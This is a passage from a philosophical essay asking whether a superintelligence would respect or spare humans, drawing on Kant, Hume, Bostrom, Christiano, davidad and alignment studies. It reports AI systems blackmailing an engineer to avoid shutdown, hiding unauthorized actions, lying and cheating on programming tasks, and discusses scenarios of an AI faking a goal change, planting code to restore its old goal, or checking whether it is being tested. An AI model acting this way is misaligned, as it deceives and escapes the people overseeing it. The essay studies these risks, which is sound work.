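Patel's objection applies equally to respect for general reasoners, since most of those would be AIs too. But Sutskever was proposing something for developers to build, not predicting that a superintelligence would care about us however they built it.

### Respecting reasoners or making more of them

Suppose a man says he values friendship, but abandons an old friend because he could use the time to make two new ones. We'd be puzzled, because he seems to think of friendship as a quantity to increase, whereas most people who value it think they should be loyal to the friends they have.

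A superintelligence might respect reasoners, in which case it would have to take account of what each resident of the valley wanted. It might instead want as much reasoning as possible, and then it would consider other uses for the valley. The farms and houses there support four thousand slow reasoners, who spend a third of their lives asleep. The same land and water might support millions of artificial ones. Agar mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into a means of thinking. He points out that this could include the matter in our brains and bodies.

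The Kantian versions of the argument are safer for existing people. When Kant called a person an end in itself, he meant someone we must not act against, and creating one person can't make up for killing another. Gewirth's rights also belong to individual agents. Deutsch's aim of promoting the creation of knowledge is riskier, because a million new minds might create more knowledge than existing people do.

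Respect for existing people also doesn't necessarily protect future generations. A machine could leave every resident of a valley unharmed and still take so much of the surrounding land that they had nowhere for their children to live, and there might be nobody left in the valley a century later.

### One part in two billion

Sparing the valley would reduce the machine's computing power by a tenth. Sparing the whole planet might take a much smaller share of its resources once the machine had spread beyond Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sky (roughly one part in two billion), so leaving a gap for our sunlight would reduce the machine's energy by that fraction.

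Yudkowsky doesn't find this reassuring. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that just because he can afford it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would spare us just because doing so would take so little of its resources. But Arnault has no particular reason to give you the money. He might if he cared about you slightly and you would die without it.

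Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* tries to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all of it that came from Earth. In a later online exchange with Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether an AI would be that indifferent. He pointed out that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures have no power over them. We kill cows, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on helping whatever weak beings existed. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he found it strange to be confident that an AI would care about such beings less than a trillionth as much as it cared about everything else.

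He also argued that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy is unlikely to disappear through competition. He added that developers train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind to them. He saw no good argument that this would produce less kindness than evolution did, since human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it.

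Even if a machine cared about us only slightly, the degree of care would matter. If the Sun were its only source of energy, a billionth of that energy would be about twice the sunlight Earth receives, while a trillionth would be only about a 450th of that sunlight. If it controlled thousands of stars, a trillionth of its energy would easily be enough to match all of Earth's sunlight. Christiano made a similar distinction, and thought humans wouldn't have to die if the share was a billionth. But he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because people could die in the conflict or because the AI industrialised the planet too quickly.

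Soares accepted that a trillionth might be enough if the machine spent it in precisely the right way, but he thought few ways would work. Some ways of satisfying what weak creatures want would ruin them. For example, a machine might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive. He also doubted that humans are kind in the sense Christiano had in mind. Soares might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but if the same money could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, he would spend it on that instead. The machine might likewise spend a tiny budget for humans on turning us into something it liked better.

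Christiano replied that most people who want to help a creature and find that it hates the help will try something else. You don't need a perfect theory of what someone would want on reflection to see that they don't want to die. This seems right, and it is close to what Kant meant by respect. Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view, giving more weight to the possibility that a machine with haphazard goals would keep people alive and change them instead of killing them. He thought the argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand, but he wasn't sure what he would finally conclude.

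Another participant thought that slight kindness might not survive reflection. A machine that thought harder about what it valued might see no reason to favour the beings already alive, and might replace them with others it would rather be kind to. Others answered that a machine which cared about us even slightly would try to avoid reflection that led to a result it found horrifying, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

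Even if Christiano is right, the residents might lose their homes. A machine willing to give them only a billionth of its resources wouldn't give up a tenth of its computing power for them. It might move them to another valley, which is much better than letting them drown but isn't the respect they were hoping for. Sparing Earth would also mean giving up a lot at first, because almost everything the machine could use would be on this planet until it had built its collectors in space.

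### Persons who cannot share a place

In Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock defends his fellow Jews by asking Christians whether Jews don't also bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. He appeals to the body and weaknesses they share. Humans couldn't make this appeal to a superintelligence, which doesn't bleed and might survive the loss of any one machine.

Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016) observe in *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* that we tend to expect any persons we meet, even those from other planets, to have the same reasons for mutual respect and tolerance that we have towards each other. They doubt we can safely assume this of artificial persons, whose nature might be so different from ours that we and they could not live peacefully in the same territory.

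This could happen even if people and machines sincerely regarded each other as persons, because each might find the other's ordinary life intolerable. People need mild temperatures, clean water and air with plenty of oxygen. Computers run better in the cold, and oxygen slowly corrodes their metal parts. A large enough population of machines might make a region too hot for people just by operating, and people could prevent this only by limiting how much the machines could think.

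Lawrence and colleagues focus on sharing a particular place, so distance might help protect humans. A superintelligence could move its computers to the asteroids and leave Earth to us. But it would begin here, among our power stations and factories, and it would have to be willing to spend time and resources on leaving.

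## Would self-interest make a superintelligence treat humans well?

Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the right change because a reputation for honesty is good for business, not for the customers' sake. A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans might treat them well for the same kind of reason, and humans might gladly settle for that. They would need to have something it wants, or be able to do something it fears, for as long as they live alongside it, but they wouldn't need a moral truth or a proof that one reasoner must value another. Being general reasoners would help only if that is what makes them useful or dangerous to it.

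### What almost any goal requires

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain goals help with nearly every final goal, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them even if we don't know the agents' final goals. His list includes staying in existence, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom doubts that a machine with modest aims would stop acquiring resources fairly soon. Suppose a machine wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has no reason to stop if checking doesn't interfere with anything it cares about. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around it. Collecting that matter would take little effort, because a single probe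 that could copy itself would eventually reach a large part of the observable universe.

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The residents of the valley live beside a river that the machine wants, and they could sabotage its dam. Their ability to reason makes them more of a threat than a flock of sheep, which would need the same grass and water but wouldn't cut a power line or build a rival machine. So being general reasoners gives a self-interested superintelligence a reason to get rid of us.

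Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange things so that promoting human welfare was a superintelligence's best way of achieving its goals. But if a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi later expected to calculate more of them by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He also accepts that a superintelligence might act differently if it wasn't sure whether equally powerful minds existed.

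### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a species that lives among us and is rational, but so weak in body and mind that it can never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing and would have to give up whatever we wanted. Since Hume stipulates that the creatures are rational, he doesn't think being a fellow reasoner is enough to be owed justice.

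Hume's conclusion follows from his view that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. If everyone had more than enough food and drink, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, whoever owns it. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that the requirement of rough equality is new in the *Enquiry*. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice.

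Even a very rich superintelligence would have reason to take what humans own if, like Bostrom's machine, it had a use for everything. In Hume's land of plenty, where food and drink are free, your neighbour leaves your field alone because he has no use for it. Humans also couldn't count on gentle treatment, since a purely self-interested machine lacks the compassion that Hume could assume in people.

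Hume's real examples are more complicated. He thought we plainly stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" and led them to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans misjudged how unequal the two sides were. His last example is women, whom men in many countries had reduced to something like slavery. He thought women could usually break up this alliance of men by charm and persuasion. The residents might be persuasive too, but the women Hume described were dealing with men who wanted their company.

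### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that people can gain a lot by cooperating, but each can usually gain more by cheating while the others keep their word. If everyone cheats, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gauthier argued that people who are disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves can trust one another, and so do better than people who cheat whenever it benefits them. He thought morality consists of the rules that such people would agree to.

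His rules can be generous to the weak. In 2013 he proposed looking at the share of its possible gain that each party gets, and choosing the outcome in which the smallest share is as large as possible. Suppose the machine and the residents could together produce 100 megawatts that neither could produce alone, and either could in principle take all of it. The rule would divide the megawatts evenly, even though the machine is much stronger, because any other split would give one side less than half of its possible gain.

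Gauthier also ruled out entering a bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off, so the machine couldn't flood half the valley and then bargain over the rest. His reason was that people won't reliably keep an agreement forced on them. But that reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that could easily make the residents comply.

The bigger problem is whether humans would qualify for the bargain at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each party must be able to add something to what the group produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this requirement could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals from justice. In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark finds a related difficulty in Rawls, who bases claims to justice on personhood but also accepts Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of equal ability.

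General reasoning helps the residents here because it lets them make agreements, which sheep can't do. But if the machine can produce all 100 megawatts by itself, there is nothing to bargain over, however reliably the residents keep their word.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore us often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could do plenty of things we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls and chasing other insects off crops.

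Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, so $5 might be enough to tempt the ants away from foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. According to Grace, we don't hire the ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. Nor can we offer them a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen.

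The comparison with ants fails here because a superintelligence could talk to us. It might have ideas we could never grasp, but as Grace says, we wouldn't need them to understand "go over there and we won't kill you."

She concedes that ants can do things we can't, whereas machines will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. Ants are useful because they are tiny and numerous, which has nothing to do with how well they think. Our usefulness may also have nothing to do with how well we think. A superintelligence would have less use for our reasoning than for almost anything else about us, because reasoning is what it does best. It might want our hands or our local knowledge for a while, and general reasoning would let us learn whatever jobs were left, but it would then value us for our labour rather than for being general reasoners like itself.

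Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can be worth trading with to get it out of the way. The residents could offer to leave quietly in return for new homes, which might take the machine fewer resources than a fight. But their offer is worth only as much as the trouble they could cause, so if the machine could remove them without any trouble, it would have no self-interested reason to accept.

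### When trade stops paying

According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This is a reason to think that the weaker party always has something to sell.

Suppose that in an hour one of the machine's robots can grow 100 kilograms of grain or repair 20 turbines, while a resident can grow one kilogram or repair two turbines. A repair takes the robot three minutes, and growing two kilograms of grain takes it 72 seconds. If the machine gives a resident two kilograms of grain for each repair, it saves 108 seconds of robot time. The resident earns four kilograms an hour instead of growing one.

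In an eight-hour day she makes 16 repairs and saves the machine about 29 minutes. But she needs a house, water and land. If the machine could use her share of the valley to power a robot for an extra 20 minutes a day, it would still do better by keeping her. If it then invented better solar panels, the same land could power a robot for two hours a day. Her 16 repairs would take a robot only 48 minutes, so even if she worked for nothing, the machine would gain by taking her land.

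The theory of comparative advantage correctly predicts that two sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. But it assumes that both sides keep what they own, and a superintelligence might not respect human property rights.

Land use suggests how hard it would be for people's work to be worth the resources they need. A person runs on about 100 watts. Crops usually store less than one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them as food, while a solar panel turns about 20 per cent into electricity. Covered with panels, a field that feeds one person could therefore supply a machine with at least 2,000 watts. While robots are scarce and clumsy, a person's work may be well worth giving up that electricity. As robots become cheaper and better, it gets harder to see what work a person could do that would be.

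She could retrain, which a horse couldn't do when the tractor arrived. But she would need to find work worth more than her land, and the machine could learn the new job too.

### Changing a goal to win trust

Humans will be in their strongest bargaining position early on, while they can still switch the machine off. But it could promise them anything at that stage and break the promise later.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it knows that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would probably guess this. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers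 want, and later makes its code easier for them to check. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Because its goal has changed, it doesn't want to turn everyone into paperclips when it eventually becomes powerful enough to do so.

This is more promising for the residents than selling repairs. The machine would start caring about people for a selfish reason, but would keep caring after that reason was gone. Agents usually have reason to protect their final goals, but this is one of the exceptions.

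Miller and colleagues say that a machine that changes its own goals will probably, in most cases, expect the change to serve its old goal, care how others treat it, and have goals that others can at least partly see. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change its goals.

Even a weaker machine would rather fake the change if it could. It might also change its goal sincerely but hide something like a computer virus in its code to restore the old goal later. In the story, the reformed machine worries that its past self did this and uses considerable resources to search for the virus. So the people who could switch the machine off would have to be better at detecting its goals than it was at disguising them. Their success would depend on their skill at inspecting machines, not on whether they and the machine belonged to the same class of minds.

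Miller and colleagues also consider a universe in which thousands of equally advanced machines compete to survive. Each would gradually give up more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a less tempting target, until they all had nearly the same goals. Because the machines would be trying to impress one another, humans would benefit only if the machines judged each other partly by how they treated the weak. Miller and colleagues suggest that a machine which took over the solar system might expect to meet its equals one day, and think that they would infer something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth. Those equals might see mercy as a sign that it could be trusted, or as a waste of the planet's resources.

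### Someone may be watching

A superintelligence might also spare the residents because it suspected it was being tested. It might think that its developers had built a fake valley to see what it would do or, as Bostrom suggests, that it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence.

Suppose a superintelligence will keep all its computing power if it floods a real valley, but lose everything if the valley turns out to be a test. If it spares the valley, it keeps nine-tenths of its power either way. It should then spare the valley if it thinks the chance of a test is above 10 per cent. Once it had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could spare the whole Earth by giving up a far smaller share of its power. If that share were one part in two billion, a chance of just over one in two billion that the Earth was a test would be enough reason to spare it.

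This calculation assumes that the testers want mercy. They might be checking whether the machine wastes resources, and at odds of one in two billion it is hard to say which kind of tester is more likely. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a stranger threatens a paperclip-making machine with a cosmic catastrophe and the machine gives in because the chance that the threat is real isn't quite zero. They suggest that a machine might alter itself to stop responding to such threats. It might then also ignore testers who are very unlikely to exist.

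If a test were more probable, the residents would be safe only as long as the machine couldn't tell a test from the real situation. A machine that behaved well because it might be in a test would have a strong incentive to find out whether it was.

### Agreements with distant minds

Other arguments apply even if no one is watching. Bostrom mentions an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. If it is kind to them, it gets evidence that they are being kind to it. This would help the residents only if the machine saw its choice as one about how the strong treat the weak in general, and thought that it might be among the weak somewhere else. Otherwise it could be kind to its distant counterparts and still flood the valley.

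Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that two civilisations that could never communicate might still work out what each would agree to, and keep to that agreement. He thinks they would do better to look for norms that a great many civilisations would accept than to make deals one at a time. His best candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, garden fences and national borders, which outsiders should cross only with the consent of whoever is inside. A superintelligence that followed this norm would not flood people's homes without their consent.

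But Critch strongly suspects that these norms are "not so compelling that AI technologies would automatically discover and obey them". Humans often break them, after all. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* added that a very powerful agent has less reason than most to fear how others will treat it, and that humans may not be advanced enough to count as parties. We may even have disqualified ourselves by how we treat animals. Another commenter suggested that the parties would be those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them. That standard might include some humans, but babies couldn't meet it.

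*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) starts from an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow and can't contact each other, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks what civilisations of every kind would say if they had to call something "good" or "bad" and were all trying to give the same answer. He thinks simple questions, such as whether lying is bad, could have a natural answer. He says this wouldn't show that lying is bad. It also wouldn't show that a machine would stop lying, since a machine could predict everyone's answer perfectly and ignore it.

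A commenter on Critch's essay pointed out that the answer may depend on the question's wording. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that stealing is bad, but it would more naturally say that stealing from your own group is bad and stealing from others is good. Superintelligences could likewise agree never to flood one another's valleys while still flooding humans' valleys.

Vals and davidad discuss a much bolder theory in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation published in January 2026. The researcher davidad, who runs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, believes that all logically consistent universes exist and that minds in some of them simulate others. On this theory, a way of life becomes more real the more often these minds choose to simulate it. They would form coalitions to favour one another's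 ways of life, and davidad thinks that being ethical means being favoured by the largest coalition.

According to davidad, the coalition's rules would have to benefit everyone, because nobody can use force against a universe they can only think about. Its members would also value diversity, since aliens who simulated our world might discover whole forms of art that they could never have invented. Humans' differences from other beings would therefore give them something to offer besides labour.

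The residents could rely on this only if davidad is right about which universes exist, there is one largest coalition, and the machine wants to belong to it. A commenter called the theory "only a promissory note" and asked whether the coalition's aims are compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Even if they are, the argument against coercion works only at a distance, because the machine can't invade another universe but can easily flood a valley. It could also keep records of the residents' songs and stories and still flood their valley.

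Davidad also does not expect every powerful machine to join. After the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, davidad began to think that dangerous strategic abilities could develop without wisdom. Davidad still uses AlphaZero, a later program, as an example of how training from scratch can produce a cold optimiser with no morality. Most of davidad's hope is for systems that learn from human writing before they begin to pursue goals.

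## Do language models learn a shared idea of goodness?

In a January 2026 debate with Alfour on LessWrong, David Dalrymple (davidad) argued that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models went from just mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. His hope for systems that learn from human writing rests on this claim.

He calls goodness a "natural abstraction", meaning roughly a concept that very different minds would form because it picks out a real pattern. He compares it to the integral in calculus. Students learn many seemingly unrelated tricks for working out integrals, but he expects aliens would have mostly the same ones. He doesn't claim that models always behave well. A student who understands differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam, but these differ from the mistakes of a student who doesn't, and are more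 likely to be corrected by practice.

Davidad accepts that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. But he thinks that in practice, the most efficient way for developers to build a strategically able machine is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and "correct" them by looking for more coherent versions. A moral realist hopes that a superintelligence would work out for itself that flooding an inhabited valley is wrong. If davidad is right, the superintelligence would already have learned this by reading, and further thought would improve its understanding.

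### How davidad changed his mind

Davidad read a book by Ray Kurzweil in 1999, when he was eight, and grew up believing that extremely clever machines would also be extremely wise. He gave up this belief because of AlphaGo Zero more than AlphaGo. AlphaGo had learned from a huge number of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with none and became much better, so its skill evidently didn't depend on learning from people. He later worked on containing AI at ARIA, where his programme treated unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", useful but only inside a carefully engineered vessel.

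He also questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they weren't, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be heading in the right direction.

In January 2026 he told Vals and davidad's readers that he put the risk at 5 to 8 per cent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from later that year, gives his estimate as less than 5 per cent, down from 70-something per cent in 2022. He still thinks this is far too high. If humanity could coordinate, he would favour a pause of about twelve years to bring the risk down to 2 per cent, but he doesn't believe a slowdown is politically possible.

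### Alfour's reply

Gabriel Alfour, who has trained many language models and wants people to slow AI progress, thinks that neither humans nor models have found a natural abstraction of goodness. In his view, people reason fairly well about morality in situations close to their ordinary experience and badly everywhere else. He argues that if morality were like integration in calculus, we would have a standard definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems.

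Davidad answered that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined the integral. He suggested that the rights to life and property and the rule of law might be similar early results in morality. Alfour replied that these rights come with so many qualifications that we clearly don't understand them. Davidad is right that a concept can be real before anyone defines it, but people could check the area of a circle by measuring one. The two had disagreed about the morality of abortion earlier in the conversation, and neither proposed a measurement that would settle it.

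Alfour also says that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the phrasing, and that they often deceive him. Davidad agrees about the deception and blames it on hostile instructions, such as warnings in capital letters never to use a certain tool, and on training that rewards models for cheating on programming tasks. He says that today's models have learned what goodness is but don't reliably act on it.

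This concession is a serious problem for anyone using his claim to defend the argument from general reasoning, because the motivation premise was supposed to rule out a model that understands goodness and deceives people anyway.

Most of davidad's evidence comes from talking to models. He says that question-and-answer tests can't capture the kind of goodness he means, but that someone with more than a thousand hours' experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour thinks that long conversations change the person judging, because we pick up associations and tastes from whatever we spend our time with and start imagining how it would react to our ideas. He compares davidad to someone who spends 90 per cent of their time on New Atheist forums. Alfour would give more weight to an impression formed by putting models in many real moral situations and recording how they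 acted.

Davidad accepts much of this. He says he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgement, and he wants some people to avoid them completely in case the models mislead everyone else. In the podcast he describes his evidence as "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", so the rest of us can't give it much weight. His 5 per cent includes the danger that he is wrong about models becoming wise, so that figure also depends on evidence nobody else can examine.

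Alfour has made one checkable prediction, that much of the confusion about what morality is, and about the classic moral dilemmas, will have cleared up by 2032. He would be impressed by solutions to a few lasting disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prison, if the solutions became common knowledge and chatbots hadn't simply talked people into them.

### A mirror of what people approve of

A model that explains well why flooding a valley would be wrong may have understood something about goodness, or it may have learned what kind of answer thoughtful people like. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so we should expect good answers in either case.

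The podcast's host had the model Claude Fable 5 write an introduction to davidad's interview. The introduction includes the objection that the model would agree with davidad if his theory were right, but also if the model were "a very high-fidelity mirror of what wise-sounding humans approve". Alfour similarly says that models can learn our understanding of goodness more easily than goodness itself.

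The residents couldn't rely on a machine that only mirrored people's values, because its behaviour would depend on who was using it. If its owners wanted the dam and gave a moving speech about progress, it might be persuaded. It might also stop seeking approval once nobody could punish it. But it could come to hold the values sincerely, as a child who is polite only to please her parents may grow into a sincerely polite adult. Asking the machine won't tell us which kind it is. We can learn more by training a model on one kind of behaviour and seeing what else changes.

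### Bad code and bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. When they then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the retrained model's answers praised Nazis or said that AIs should enslave humans.

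The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't turn hostile, so the code alone can't explain the change. The change seems to have depended on what kind of assistant would write insecure code without being asked and without telling the user.

Davidad concludes that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale. Training a model to do one bad thing moves it towards evil in general, and training it to do one good thing should move it towards good. He thinks most models start slightly on the good side because the people whose writing they learned from are pretty good on average.

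The experiment suggests that models link different kinds of good conduct with each other, and likewise different kinds of bad conduct, but human writing already makes these links. The villain in a novel who poisons the well usually lies to his friends too, and a model that has read thousands of novels would learn to expect this. The links could therefore reflect our stories rather than something every general reasoner would discover. The experiment also shows that training on just 6,000 pieces of bad code can turn a model against people, so understanding goodness doesn't make a model strongly attached to it.

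### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has better evidence that good conduct can spread. In earlier tests, researchers put models in fictional dilemmas, and in one of them some Claude models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which didn't prepare it to act by itself using software tools, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

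They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version misbehaved in tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| What the model learned from | How often it misbehaved |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
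| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The examples that worked best were very different from the tests, because in them a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues could also get the rate down to about 1 per cent with examples that resembled the tests, but this took about 28 times as much text. The model trained on the advice examples also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

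The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though they hadn't designed the stories to be about blackmail.

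These results support davidad's view that a lesson about goodness in one situation can affect a model's conduct in a very different one. They also fit his view that understanding matters, since examples with reasons worked much better than examples without them. The experiments show that a model can absorb a moral outlook, but because people at Anthropic chose and wrote down the values, they don't show that a model would have found this outlook by itself. Kutasov and colleagues also noticed that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The models had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully adopting it.

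### When training rewards results

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) agrees that present language models aren't ruthless, but doesn't think this is much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. He thinks an AI that does impressive things must have some way of finding effective actions, and that only two ways work in practice. It can imitate people, and so pick up ordinary human restraint, or it can search for whatever actions produce a desired result. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning get theirs from search.

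According to Byrnes, agents that search for results are ruthless by default because they use any means available. If developers teach such an agent that lying is bad, it learns that getting caught lying is bad. If they teach it that human happiness is good, it may drug people to make sure they are happy.

Byrnes argues that imitation can't lead to superintelligence. Humans got from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them the answers. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could make that kind of progress. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would succeed only if they judged ideas by their results, and that over the centuries what they had learned from us would be diluted until it hardly mattered.

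A commenter objected that humans pursue results too, but social instincts keep most of us from being ruthless. Perhaps a model that first learned restraint by imitating people could keep it while learning to pursue results. Byrnes accepts that evolution made humans less ruthless, but says nobody yet knows how to do the same for a machine.

Since Byrnes wrote this in February 2026, models have found many mathematical results that no human had found, so they can go beyond what people have written, at least in mathematics. Byrnes could reply that they are still a long way from founding new sciences in a sealed box. He could also credit their success to reinforcement learning, but that would mean the danger he describes is closer than he thought.

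Davidad agrees with Byrnes more than one might expect. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to make a model good by training it from scratch with reinforcement learning alone. He also wants developers to stop rewarding models just for passing automatic checks, and instead have a model judge its own work against written principles. He is more hopeful than Byrnes partly because he expects market pressure to limit harmful training, since "a misaligned product doesn't sell". The podcast's host wasn't so sure, and I expect customers would notice a model that lies about its code much sooner than one that would betray them in a rare emergency.

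Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so we can't infer from it what would happen if developers rewarded a model for winning. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

### A less encouraging report from Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a gloomier account from the same company. Lindsey, who belongs to the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't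 allowed to take.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training generalised badly, since examples that closely resembled their tests improved the test results but not behaviour in the broader audit. But they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, while Lindsey, writing seven months later, described problems with much more capable ones. Lindsey's assessment is therefore probably a better guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

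Davidad could blame the problems Lindsey describes on too much reinforcement learning. He explains o3's lying this way, and also the faults of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which he considers steps in the wrong direction. He may be right, but if he credits human writing for every good model and blames reinforcement learning for every bad one, no model can count against his theory. To test it, someone would have to measure how much reinforcement learning each model received, and only then judge how good the model was.

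OpenAI's decision gives some support to his claim about market pressure, since the company held back a product it had planned to sell. It could do so only because the tests revealed the problem. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to spot.

### Inheritance or convergence?

A girl who grows up in Lyon will probably speak French because the people around her do, not because she has discovered that it is the correct language. A language model that objects to drowning someone may have inherited this value from our books in much the same way. The value could still be sincere and lasting, but it wouldn't show that a machine trained differently would share it.

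Davidad thinks morality is discovered as well as inherited, and that different cultures have found moral truths much as ancient Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians both found the quadratic equation. Such agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. Nearly all of today's models were trained on the same books, so their agreement with us or with one another is weak evidence of convergence. AlphaZero learned without human examples and acquired no morality, but it only played board games, so it is weak evidence about general reasoners.

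*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first learned from different documents about how they were meant to behave. We would expect this if models inherit their values. Davidad could answer that neither model had reflected for long, and that they might still converge later.

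He compares this convergence to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point inside it. The bottom represents what he thinks his largest coalition of minds would favour, and he places human culture inside the bowl but "very far from the bottom". A model that starts from human writing could therefore reach goodness by reflecting and improving itself, whereas a model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would almost certainly start outside the bowl.

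So even if davidad is right, the ability to reason about anything isn't enough to make a machine good. The machine also needs the right starting point. Häggström similarly suggests that a mind's initial goals determine which stable set of goals it reaches.

Even if a machine had learned from human writing, the people in the valley would have to worry about what else it had learned. People mostly write that it is wrong to drown villagers, but they often assume that clever creatures may use less clever ones for food and labour. A superintelligence that applied this idea to itself might conclude that it was allowed to use us. Davidad expects reflection to correct such mistakes, and he thinks good AIs should refuse to help the meat industry.

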